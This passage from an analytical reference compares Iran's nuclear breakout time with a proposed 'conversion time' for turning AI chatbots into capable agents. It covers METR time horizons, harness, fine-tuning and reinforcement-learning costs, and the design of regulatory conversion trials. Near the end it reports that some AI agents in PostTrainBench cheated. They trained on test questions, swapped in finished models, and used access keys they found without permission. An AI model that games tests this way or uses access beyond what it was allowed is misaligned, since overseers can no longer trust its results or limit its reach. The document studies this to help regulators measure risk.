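Critics also say breakout time exaggerates the danger, because a state would wait until it could make several bombs. FPRI noted that North Korea had two failed tests in a row.

The objection was strong while Iran observed the deal. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have needed more than five years to produce enough material for five bombs with the permitted centrifuges. By June 2025, its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium was enough for ten bombs and needed only about 1,260 SWU of further enrichment. At the 130 SWU a day that Lincy and Milhollin estimated for Iran's main plants, that would have taken ten days, plus the time to prepare the cascades. Because Iran could have produced material for ten bombs so quickly, it had no reason to stop at enough for one.

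The American estimate of Iran's breakout time stayed at about a week between June 2022 and June 2025, even though Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew from 43.1 kg to 440.9 kg. Iran was already so close to having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb that the extra material hardly changed the estimate.

Analysts can avoid the problem by giving times for several bombs. In June 2022 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran already had enough enriched uranium for one bomb and could have enough for a second within a month, a third in 1.5 months, a fourth in 2.75 months and a fifth in six months. Updating these estimates each year would have shown the times for the later bombs getting much shorter.

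### A reason to attack

The Arms Control Association worried that a short breakout time could become a reason for a military strike. In 2020 it argued that a strike would only delay Iran's programme and might make Iran want a bomb more. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025. How much the estimates influenced them is disputed. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence, told a conference that Iran wasn't about to produce a bomb and that Israel was taking advantage of a strategic opportunity. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, told the same conference that Iran had come "too close for comfort".

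A short breakout time makes an early attack more tempting. If Iran needed one week to produce enough uranium for a bomb and inspectors needed two weeks to detect it, a government that waited for proof could act too late. Supporters of the deal could fairly answer that this was why they had wanted a breakout time of a year.

By US estimates in the Miami Herald, the strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. But they also led to the loss of inspections at the most important sites, which those estimates leave out. If Iran needs six months longer to build a bomb but other countries need seven months longer to notice, those countries have a month less to respond than before.

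### Shortening it on purpose

When governments treat breakout time as the main measure of danger, a state can pressure them by shortening it. Iran's breaches from 2019 were gradual and mostly reversible, and Iranian officials said they would undo them in return for sanctions relief. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran responded to a critical IAEA resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

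Iran could have used its programme as leverage even if nobody had calculated a breakout time, and the estimates helped other governments judge how serious each step was. Using the programme this way was also risky for Iran, which never got the Americans back into the deal and was eventually bombed. The more practical weakness was that nobody had agreed what to do if the breakout time fell to nine months, or to six. A target needs planned responses to partial breaches as well as to a rush to build a weapon.

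### Warning that governments didn't use

Breakout time was thus a poor forecast of what Iran would do, but it was designed to estimate how much warning others would have had, and it may still have measured that well. Only an actual dash could have tested it directly. Olli Heinonen estimated that detecting an unconcealed violation would take about two weeks, which suggests that from 2022 governments could no longer count on stopping a dash at the known plants, and they knew this for three years before the strikes.

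Governments also had years of notice that the margin was shrinking. Iran took about three years to cut its breakout time from 12 months to a week, mostly through steps it announced. Better measurement wouldn't have helped much, because governments couldn't agree on a response that worked.

The IAEA board's handling of Iran suggests how slow a response can be. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's statute required the board to report that finding to the Security Council. The board put this off five times to give Iran a chance to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments. It did not report the finding until September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

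Heinonen had allowed one or two weeks for the board to act formally, but it took 15 months. The comparison is a little unfair, since the board was deliberately waiting and would presumably move faster if Iran were openly racing for a bomb. But estimates of response time should include the possibility that governments will choose to wait.

### Reporting a figure without inspectors

At the end of 2026, outsiders can't verify Iran's uranium stock, its number of working centrifuges or even whether a breakout has already begun. An analyst can still say something useful by working out several cases and naming what is missing:

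- **Uranium within reach.** The Institute estimates that 265 to 287 kg of the 60 percent stock may remain at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The IAEA believed that about half was at Isfahan. For a first bomb this disagreement hardly matters, since Iran would need only 42 kg, less than a tenth of the total. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and US agencies reportedly think Iran can still reach those at Isfahan.
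- **Working centrifuges.** Vilan says some survived the strikes. Nobody outside Iran knows how many more it has made since inspectors lost access to the workshops in 2021.
- **A place to run them.** Besides the Isfahan plant, the Institute regards Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz, as a candidate site in its Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.
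- **The starting date.** If Iran has been enriching in secret, some or all of the breakout time has already passed.

The next table gives the time needed to enrich one bomb's worth of material, using the same formulas and 6.6 SWU a year for each IR-6. The two plant sizes are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Best uranium Iran can reach | 170 IR-6s | 1,000 IR-6s |
|---|---|---|
| 60% stock | 6 weeks | 1 week |
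| 20% stock | 5½ months | 4 weeks |
| 5% stock | 18 months | 3 months |

The answers run from a week to a year and a half. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the cases aren't equally likely and the average wouldn't describe any of them. It is better to publish the cases separately, say which one seems most likely, and explain why. A statement for December 2026 might read:

> If Iran can recover 42 kg of its 60 percent uranium and has 170 to 1,000 working IR-6 centrifuges, it would need one to six weeks to enrich enough material for one bomb. This excludes the time needed to recover the uranium and prepare a plant, which we cannot estimate. The stock figure dates from 13 June 2025. We have no evidence that Iran is enriching uranium, but we cannot rule out that it has already started or finished.

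Writers who repeat the stock figure can easily leave out its date. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that, according to the IAEA, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. In its June report, the agency had said it couldn't provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

The same statement should cover detection. Before the strikes, an analyst could assume regular inspections at the known plants. Now outsiders depend on satellite images and intelligence, which may reveal trucks at a tunnel entrance but not what they carry. Inspectors who got into the tunnels could count the cylinders at Isfahan fairly quickly. Finding out how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021 would take much longer and depend on production records that Iran may not want to share.

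## Defining a conversion time for AI tools

An AI conversion time would be the time a specified actor needs to turn a specified AI tool into an agent of specified ability. Changing the actor, tool or ability can change the answer a great deal, just as the choice of starting uranium changes a breakout estimate. The definition and formula given here are this reference's own.

### Two times that are easy to confuse

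Writers on AI policy already use "breakout time", but for a different and usually much longer process. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as the time a country would need to "develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in breach of an agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Countries that agreed to a halt would want to know how quickly one of them could break it. Barnett and Scher list a related open research question, which is how long an actor would take, from various starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

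The phrase "certain AI activities" is broad enough to include turning a tool into an agent. But a company might turn its chatbot into a useful agent within a week and still be years from building AI that could escape human control. Confusing these two times would be like confusing the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb with the time needed to build a missile warhead.

A September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause on AI development applied the logic of the Iran deal to the longer process of getting from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Its goal was for this process to take a skilled and well-funded team at least two to three years. The proposal defines AI as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

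The main argument is that AI speeds up research on its own successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than the fifth before it. A limit that looks well below the danger level may therefore leave little warning. The author also expected any estimate to be badly wrong. If the real time were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave a year, enough for slow institutions to react, but a one-year target would leave only four months.

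That margin for error is an improvement on the Iran target, but like that target, the proposal doesn't add up how long detection and response would take. It also overstates the contrast with uranium. Having half the material doesn't help to make the other half, but enrichment does speed up near the end, although analysts can calculate by how much in advance.

Negotiators could trade stronger models for fewer chips, much as the Iran negotiators traded uranium for centrifuges. In the proposal's example, a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as one allowing an older Anthropic model and twice as many chips. Without a unit like the SWU, negotiators could only guess at that exchange rate. The target would also be hard to reach. According to the proposal, AI was only one to two years from fully improving itself, and models anyone could download were six to eight months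 behind the best ones. A pause might therefore require companies to destroy their strongest models, and no government could recall the downloaded ones.

Any estimate of this longer time can go out of date quickly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where Cotra works. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and that AI automation probably explains most of why the faster pace has lasted. If that pace continues, work that would have taken two years at the old pace will take one.

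### Re-testing intervals in company rules

AI companies have faced a similar problem in their safety rules, because a model that passes a safety test may become more capable afterwards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better software around the model. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later in 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six.

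If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine. If progress becomes twice as fast, with effective compute growing a hundredfold a year, those times shrink to about four and five months. A testing interval set in months stays the same, so more can change between tests.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for how fast its models improve. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

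The fine-tuning intervals come closest to a conversion time, since fine-tuning is one way to turn a tool into an agent. But they were rules for how often a company should check its own models, whereas a conversion time has to cover what someone else could do with a model, often with fewer chips and less expertise.

### What has to be fixed

**The starting system.** Two chatbots can look identical to their users and have very different conversion times. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, explains that a competent agent needs more than a harness. Much of the ability comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If a chatbot's developer has already trained it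 this way and left out only the harness, most of the conversion work is done. If not, the actor may have to do that training.

An actor with a copy of the model's weights can retrain it in private. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can build a harness around it, but can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. The provider can also watch for suspicious use and close the customer's account.

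**The actor's resources** include chips, staff, money, data and, for reinforcement learning, a supply of tasks that a program can check. They also include AI. A team with a good coding agent may write a harness much faster than a team without one, so a tool's conversion time can fall even if the tool itself doesn't change.

**The permitted routes.** The main ones need different things:

| Route | What the actor does | What it needs |
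|---|---|---|
| Harness only | Connects the unchanged model to software that carries out its outputs | Access to the model |
| Training on examples | Trains the model on records of successful agents | The weights or a fine-tuning service, plus the records |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model practise tasks and strengthens what works | Usually the weights, many chips and checkable tasks |
| Replacement | Abandons the tool and uses another model that already works as an agent | A suitable model |

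Replacement can make the other routes irrelevant. METR has tested several models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. If one of these already meets the threshold, an actor has little reason to spend a month converting something else. Analysts should allow replacement when estimating how soon an actor could have an agent, but exclude it when estimating how much risk a particular tool adds.

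The clock for conversion time could start when the actor decides to build an agent, gets the weights or begins training. If it starts at training, a team that has already prepared its harness and data will look much faster, like a state that has made its bomb components in advance. The clock could stop when the agent first has the required ability or when a test confirms it.

### Choosing the ability that counts

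The simplest threshold is a closed loop of action and feedback. Reid and colleagues use it to define an agent, and an inspector can check for the loop by reading the software or watching it run.

The loop is a nearly useless endpoint for a conversion time, though. A programmer can write a short script that runs a model's commands on a computer and sends back the results. Within an afternoon, almost any modern chatbot would count as an agent, even if it got stuck on the second step. Nearly every tool would have a conversion time close to zero, so the measure couldn't show which tools were closer to being dangerous.

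A regulator learns more from a threshold of competence, such as completing tasks of a certain length, in a certain field, at a certain success rate. This needs an agreed test that specifies the harness as well as the model, because an agent's behaviour depends on both, as Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*. When researchers build the model, harness and tools into one system, they can't tell which of them caused a change in performance. Menzo and colleagues recommend recording a fixed version of each part, so that researchers can change one and hold the others constant.

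### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of competence is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent has a given chance of completing. It isn't how long the agent can work alone, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

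**success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent then completes half of eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 99 percent of five-minute tasks. Someone could truthfully give its time horizon as eight hours, two hours or five minutes, so a threshold has to include the success rate.

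A 50 percent success rate may be enough for an actor who can check the results and try again, but retrying helps less than that rate suggests. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Other work needs an agent that almost never fails, and current tests can't measure that level of reliability. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

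According to the same note, time horizons differ greatly between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. An agent that could handle eight-hour software tasks might therefore manage only 5 to 12 minutes of such work. A definition that used the phrase "an eight-hour agent" without naming the field would be ambiguous by a factor of about 100.

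Even within software, the estimates are rough. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is too wide to show whether the model was above or below an eight-hour threshold. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

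*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The measure is therefore much better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal line.

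The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor choice, because a small improvement in a model could move its horizon from one end of that range to the other.

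By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

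The update also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore meet a threshold for high competence based only on automatically checked software tasks and still lack the judgement to run a project. That lack of judgement may not matter much for some dangers, such as automated hacking.

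A regulator can avoid some of these problems by testing at the threshold instead of estimating a horizon. If the threshold is success on half of all eight-hour tasks, the regulator can collect tasks of about that length and count successes. With 50 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 50 percent would usually score between 36 and 64 percent. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to 43 to 57 percent. The regulator would also have to keep the tasks secret, or the team could train its agent on them.

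### A sample definition

A complete definition might read:

> Conversion time is the number of days that five experienced machine-learning engineers would need to turn Model T, version 1, into an agent that completes at least half of 200 secret software tasks without human help. Each task takes a human expert six to ten hours. Model T's developer sells it as a chatbot and has not trained it to act as an agent. The team has a copy of the weights, 64 chips of a named type, and public data. It may use any public harness or coding assistant and train the model further, but it may not use a stronger model's outputs for training or replace Model T with another model. The clock starts when the team has the weights and chips and begins work, and stops when the agent passes an examiner's test. The estimate is a credible worst case for 1 December 2026.

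The eight-hour level is only an example. A regulator worried about fraud might choose shorter tasks on real websites, and one worried about cyberattacks might choose hacking tasks. Because replacement is banned, the figure describes only Model T and shouldn't be quoted as the time before this team could have any agent.

The date of an estimate matters because public harnesses and coding assistants keep improving. Regulators could set an expiry date for each estimate or repeat it whenever someone releases a much better harness.

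### A working formula

The following formula gives a first estimate:

**conversion time = preparation + the larger of (GPU-hours needed / chips available) and (shortest training time) + testing**

Preparation covers building or adapting the harness, collecting tasks and setting up the training software. Dividing the job's GPU-hours by the number of chips is like dividing SWU by a plant's capacity. If a job needs 20,000 GPU-hours, 64 chips take about 313 hours, or 13 days. If a developer reports the training job in FLOP, dividing by the operations each chip actually performs in an hour gives GPU-hours. A job of 10²² FLOP on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 6,900 GPU-hours.

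Training has a minimum time because some steps have to wait for others. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a batch of tasks, training adjusts its weights, and the adjusted model attempts the next batch. More chips let the model attempt more tasks at once, but a task still can't finish until its slowest step does, and each adjustment has to wait for the one before it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation takes 14 days, training needs 20,000 GPU-hours and at least 5 days, and testing takes 7 days.

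| Chips | GPU-hours / chips (days) | Training time (days) | Conversion time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 104 | 104 | 125 |
| 64 | 13 | 13 | 34 |
| 512 | 1.6 | 5 | 26 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 5 | 26 |

Going from 8 chips to 64 saves three months, but going from 512 to 4,096 saves nothing. Extra chips stop helping at about 167, where the division gives five days. A limit on chips would therefore slow this project only if it were below that number. With more chips than that, the team could save time only by preparing faster, testing less or finding a training method with fewer steps in sequence.

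If the model needs only a harness, the training term is zero. With two days of preparation and a week of testing, the conversion time is nine days, most of it testing. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but METR often has to restart them, and its reviewers check whether the agent cheated the scoring.

An actor in a hurry could skip nearly all of the testing and try the agent on a real job, so it is better to publish the conversion time both with and without testing. In the harness-only example, an analyst would report nine days to an agent confirmed to work and two days to an untested one that might work. A regulator judging whether it could respond in time should use the two-day figure.

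The formula assumes that the first attempt succeeds. If the 64-chip team fails its test and has to train and test again, it needs another 20 days, for a total of 54. A best estimate should probably include this second attempt, but a credible worst case can leave it out if the team is using a method that has already worked for others.

The hardest number to find is how many GPU-hours of training it would take to turn the tool into an agent. There is no formula for this like the one for separative work, because the amount depends on what the model has already learned and how good the training method is. Analysts have to get it from experiments.

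## Measuring conversion time by experiment

Several research groups have turned general-purpose models into agents and published what it took. Most of them measured success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from public Python projects. The agent receives one of these and a copy of the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves on the first attempt.

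The cost depends heavily on the route. A harness needs no training at all, while published reinforcement learning runs have used thousands of GPU-hours.

### Adding a harness

A language model only takes in text and produces text. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, shows how a harness turns that text into actions, using a simulated thermostat:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available function, such as one that reads a room's temperature and one that turns on the heat.
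2. The model replies in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as the temperature reader and the living room.
3. The harness recognizes the format, runs the function and adds the result, 25°C, to the conversation.
4. It sends the whole conversation back to the model, which keeps no memory between replies.
5. The model either names another function or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

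The loop takes a few dozen lines of code. The tutorial uses a small model with about 20 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights), which needed very explicit instructions. When the request didn't mention the function for turning on the heat, the model read the temperature and then replied that it couldn't control thermostats. In another run, it turned on the heat, got an empty result, and replied that it had no access to such functions. The programmer fixed both problems by changing a few words.

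Stronger models need much less help. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, whose group created SWE-bench, have published instructions for building an agent in about 60 lines of code. The agent runs whatever command the model proposes and returns the output. Their research version, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines and solves 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. Lieret and colleagues say that is only a few percent below highly optimized agents.

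Harnesses have become simpler as scores have risen. In the original *SWE-bench* (2023), Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent of tasks when a search program picked the relevant files for it. A year later *SWE-agent* reached 12.5 percent with a purpose-built interface for reading and editing code. Both figures are for the full benchmark, which includes tasks that the Verified version leaves out, so they aren't directly comparable with 74 percent. But a 100-line loop can hardly explain a gain of that size, so most of it must have come from the models.

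SWE-bench now runs every model in the same minimal loop to compare the models themselves. Similar loops give very different results with weaker models. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, solves about 24 percent of the tasks without further training. In *mini-coder*, Dominguez measured 4 percent for a version with 4 billion parameters.

The choice of harness still matters for some models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can train other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 percent in an open-source one, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 percent in both. Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that training a model for a particular harness usually helps. A team should therefore try several harnesses before concluding that a model needs retraining,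 since each takes hours rather than weeks to set up.

### Training on recorded examples

If no harness works well enough, a team with the model's weights can fine-tune the model on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. Usually a stronger "teacher" model works through a set of tasks while software saves its reasoning, its commands and their results. Training then adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's next step. The team needs chips, a teacher, a harness and tasks.

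Conversion may not need many examples. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, used only 78. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on software and research jobs, repeating each job until it succeeded. The 78 records averaged 42,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3.3 million in all. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1 to 73.5 percent on AgencyBench, a set of ten jobs with several parts each. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0 to 34.3 percent.

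GLM-4.5's developers had built it partly for agentic work, and it already made 90.6 percent of its tool calls successfully, so this result doesn't show that 78 examples can turn a chatbot into an agent. The gains were also narrow. On seven scores outside AgencyBench, covering customer service, coding and scientific computing, GLM-4.5's average rose only from 42.1 to 45.6 percent. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0 to 57.2, but their average includes AgencyBench. The training and test material may also have been too similar, because they illustrate their examples with a request to build the board game Gomoku, which is one of AgencyBench's ten jobs.

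*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of costs. The team, working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4 to 49.5 percent, or to 54.2 percent when they let the model take in twice as much text at once.

Shen and colleagues' method makes examples cheap to produce. The teacher improves a random piece of a program, writes a description of the change, and then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. Earlier methods kept only examples whose code passed a set of tests. They found that unchecked examples worked about as well, at least at the scale they tried, so a team can produce examples from any program, even one without tests.

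The paper reports that outperforming earlier open-source agents took 40 GPU-days, or 960 GPU-hours, and cost about $2,000. This covers both producing the examples and training on them, but probably not for the paper's best model. At the reported rate of 18.7 cents per example, $1,920 buys about 10,000 examples, which would give a score of about 45 percent based on the paper's other results. The model that scored 49.5 percent learned from 25,224 examples, which would have taken about 2,400 GPU-hours at the same rate. Its teacher was also a larger model that costs more to run.

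These figures exclude the work of finding the method. Dettmers (2026), one of the researchers, describes repeated failures before the breakthrough, and earlier work that took a model with 8 billion parameters from 0 to 24 percent. A team that copies the published method can skip most of that work. The preparation time in a conversion estimate therefore depends on whether the actor is inventing a method or following one.

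### Practising with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. Besides the weights, chips and checkable tasks, the team needs many isolated computer environments where the model can run code safely.

*DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the research group Agentica, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 programming tasks. Training used 64 H100 chips for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score from 23 to 42.2 percent. The headline figure of 59 percent is for an agent that makes 16 attempts at each task and uses other software to pick the best one, so it isn't comparable with first-attempt scores.

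The training environments were a constraint, as well as the chips. Each round of training ran 512 attempts at once, eight at each of 64 tasks, with a separate environment for every attempt. This load, combined with other experiments, crashed the software that managed the environments, so the team had to move the environments to a cluster that could grow to more than 1,000 processor cores.

Shen and colleagues cite a newer run, SkyRL-Agent, that reached 39.4 percent from the same starting model with 4,601 GPU-hours. Both runs scored far below Gemini 3 Pro's 74 percent, so they don't show how many GPU-hours it would take to match a leading commercial model.

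Reinforcement learning works badly on a weak model, because a model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from. The SkyRL model reached only 9.4 percent when it had 8 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Shen and colleagues reached 31.7 percent by fine-tuning a model of the same smaller size. With fine-tuning, however, the student rarely becomes much better than its teacher. Teams might therefore fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning, but that might not work. When Together AI tried it with examples from two Claude models, the scores hadn't improved after 100 rounds.

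### Clock time with 64 and 1,000 chips

The next table estimates how long each kind of training would take with more chips. It leaves out preparation and testing.

| Method | GPU-hours | 64 chips | 1,000 chips, by division alone | 1,000 chips, with steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only (mini-SWE-agent) | 0 | none | none | none |
| Fine-tuning (SERA, about 45%) | 960 | 15 hours | 1 hour | 3½ hours |
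| Reinforcement learning (DeepSWE, 42%) | 9,216 | 6 days | 9 hours | 3½ days |

DeepSWE was trained in 200 consecutive rounds. The team allowed 20 minutes for each attempt and 5 minutes to test the result. If the slowest attempt in every round uses all of that time, a round takes 25 minutes and 200 rounds take 83 hours, however many chips the team has. With 64 chips, the average round took 43 minutes. On these assumptions, having more than about 110 chips would not shorten the training.

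The table's fine-tuning estimate is based on 1,000 successive updates to the weights at 10 seconds each, plus 40 minutes for the teacher's two attempts, which must run one after the other. These figures are rough guesses. They give a minimum time of about 3.4 hours, and adding chips beyond about 280 doesn't shorten it.

A team in a hurry could shorten the reinforcement learning by cutting the time limits, starting a new round before the slowest attempts finish, or running more attempts in fewer rounds. Extra chips would also speed up each attempt if they meant fewer attempts shared each chip. If rounds took 10 minutes, 200 of them would take 33 hours. For a credible worst case, an analyst should use a figure like that rather than three and a half days.

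Preparation and testing further reduce the advantage of a large cluster. If they take three weeks in total, the reinforcement learning project takes 27 days with 64 chips and 24½ days with 1,000, a reduction of only 9 percent.

### Starting without agent training

The experiments so far began with models that could already use tools to some extent. Shen and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B over an older model partly because it called tools better. Their results show how much it takes to improve a mediocre agent, and converting a model not trained to use tools might take much more.

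A closer test starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't had the training that makes it a useful assistant. In PostTrainBench, AI agents receive a base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to train it. One of the tests, function calling, requires the trained model to produce a single correct tool call. The four base models, with up to about 4 billion parameters each, averaged 1.5 percent on this test before training. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), three of them scored zero and the fourth scored 6 percent. Including worked examples in the prompt raised the average only to 1.7 percent.

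After training by Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 75.9 percent, compared with 85.0 percent for the developers' own finished versions. Teaching a small base model to call a function can therefore take ten GPU-hours or less, about $30 of chip time. But a single call is one step of the loop, and an agent has to choose dozens of them in a sensible order.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) reports results for complete agents. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model with 72 billion parameters, reached 43.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2. The base version of GLM-4.5-Air reached 35.2 percent. Fine-tuning alone can turn a base model into a fairly competent agent. However, these models' earlier training data probably included a lot of computer code, which a more limited system's might not.

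One experiment removes that advantage. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model that learned only from text written before 1931, so it has no knowledge of digital computers. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm fine-tuned this model on 100,000 recorded programming attempts, using eight A100 chips. The agent solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.5 percent.

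That is remarkable for a model whose initial training text predates computers, but it is far below any useful threshold. Ignorance of computers may not be the main reason for the low score, because a companion model initially trained on web text and then given the same fine-tuning reached only 5.75 percent. Something else probably limited both models, such as the amount of initial training or the fine-tuning method.

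None of these experiments began with a narrow system, such as one that only translates text or reads medical scans, so it is still unknown how much effort converting one would take.

### Designing a conversion trial

Published results can suggest a range, but a regulator who needs a figure for a particular tool has to test that tool. In a conversion trial, several teams with a fixed budget try to turn the tool into an agent while examiners record what the teams use.

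PostTrainBench is a useful precedent. It fixes the time and the chips, gives the agents no starter code, and scores the trained models on test questions they weren't allowed to train on. It also shows why examiners need to watch for cheating. Some agents trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model instead of training the one they were given, and some used access keys they found to generate data without permission. Human teams competing for a bonus might be tempted to cheat too.

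For Model T, the chatbot in the sample definition of conversion time, a trial could work like this:

1. **Budget.** Each team has five engineers, 64 chips and 30 days. That is 46,080 GPU-hours, or about $92,000 at $2 an hour, plus salaries.
2. **Teams.** At least five teams work separately and don't share results until the end. They earn a bonus for success. The tool's developer may enter a team but doesn't choose the others, because it may benefit from a long conversion time.
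3. **Tasks.** Examiners write 200 new tasks and keep them secret. The teams get a separate practice set of similar difficulty.
4. **Stopping.** A team stops when it passes the official test or runs out of time or chips. It may take the test twice, with new tasks the second time.
5. **Records.** Each team logs its working hours, GPU-hours, software, training data and failed runs. It saves a copy of the model each time its total GPU-hours double.
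6. **Calibration.** The teams also work on a second model that has a hidden ability known to the examiners.

Public tasks wouldn't be good enough, because the answers may be in a model's training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned to solve SWE-bench or have memorized it, and cites OpenAI's decision that year to stop using SWE-bench Verified. For the same reason, scores on that benchmark are more useful for comparing training methods on one model than for measuring what an agent could do on unfamiliar code.

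The limit on official tests keeps teams from retaking the test until they pass by luck. Suppose an agent must complete at least half of the 200 tasks to pass, and its true success rate is 45 percent. It has about a 9 percent chance of passing a single test. Over ten tests, each with new tasks, its chance of passing at least once would be about 60 percent.

### Reading the learning curve

The saved copies let examiners plot ability against resources, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. Shen and colleagues published such a curve for Qwen3-32B, with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The next table converts their costs into GPU-hours at $2 per GPU-hour.

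| Training examples | GPU-hours | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.4% |
| 400 | 37 | 33.5% |
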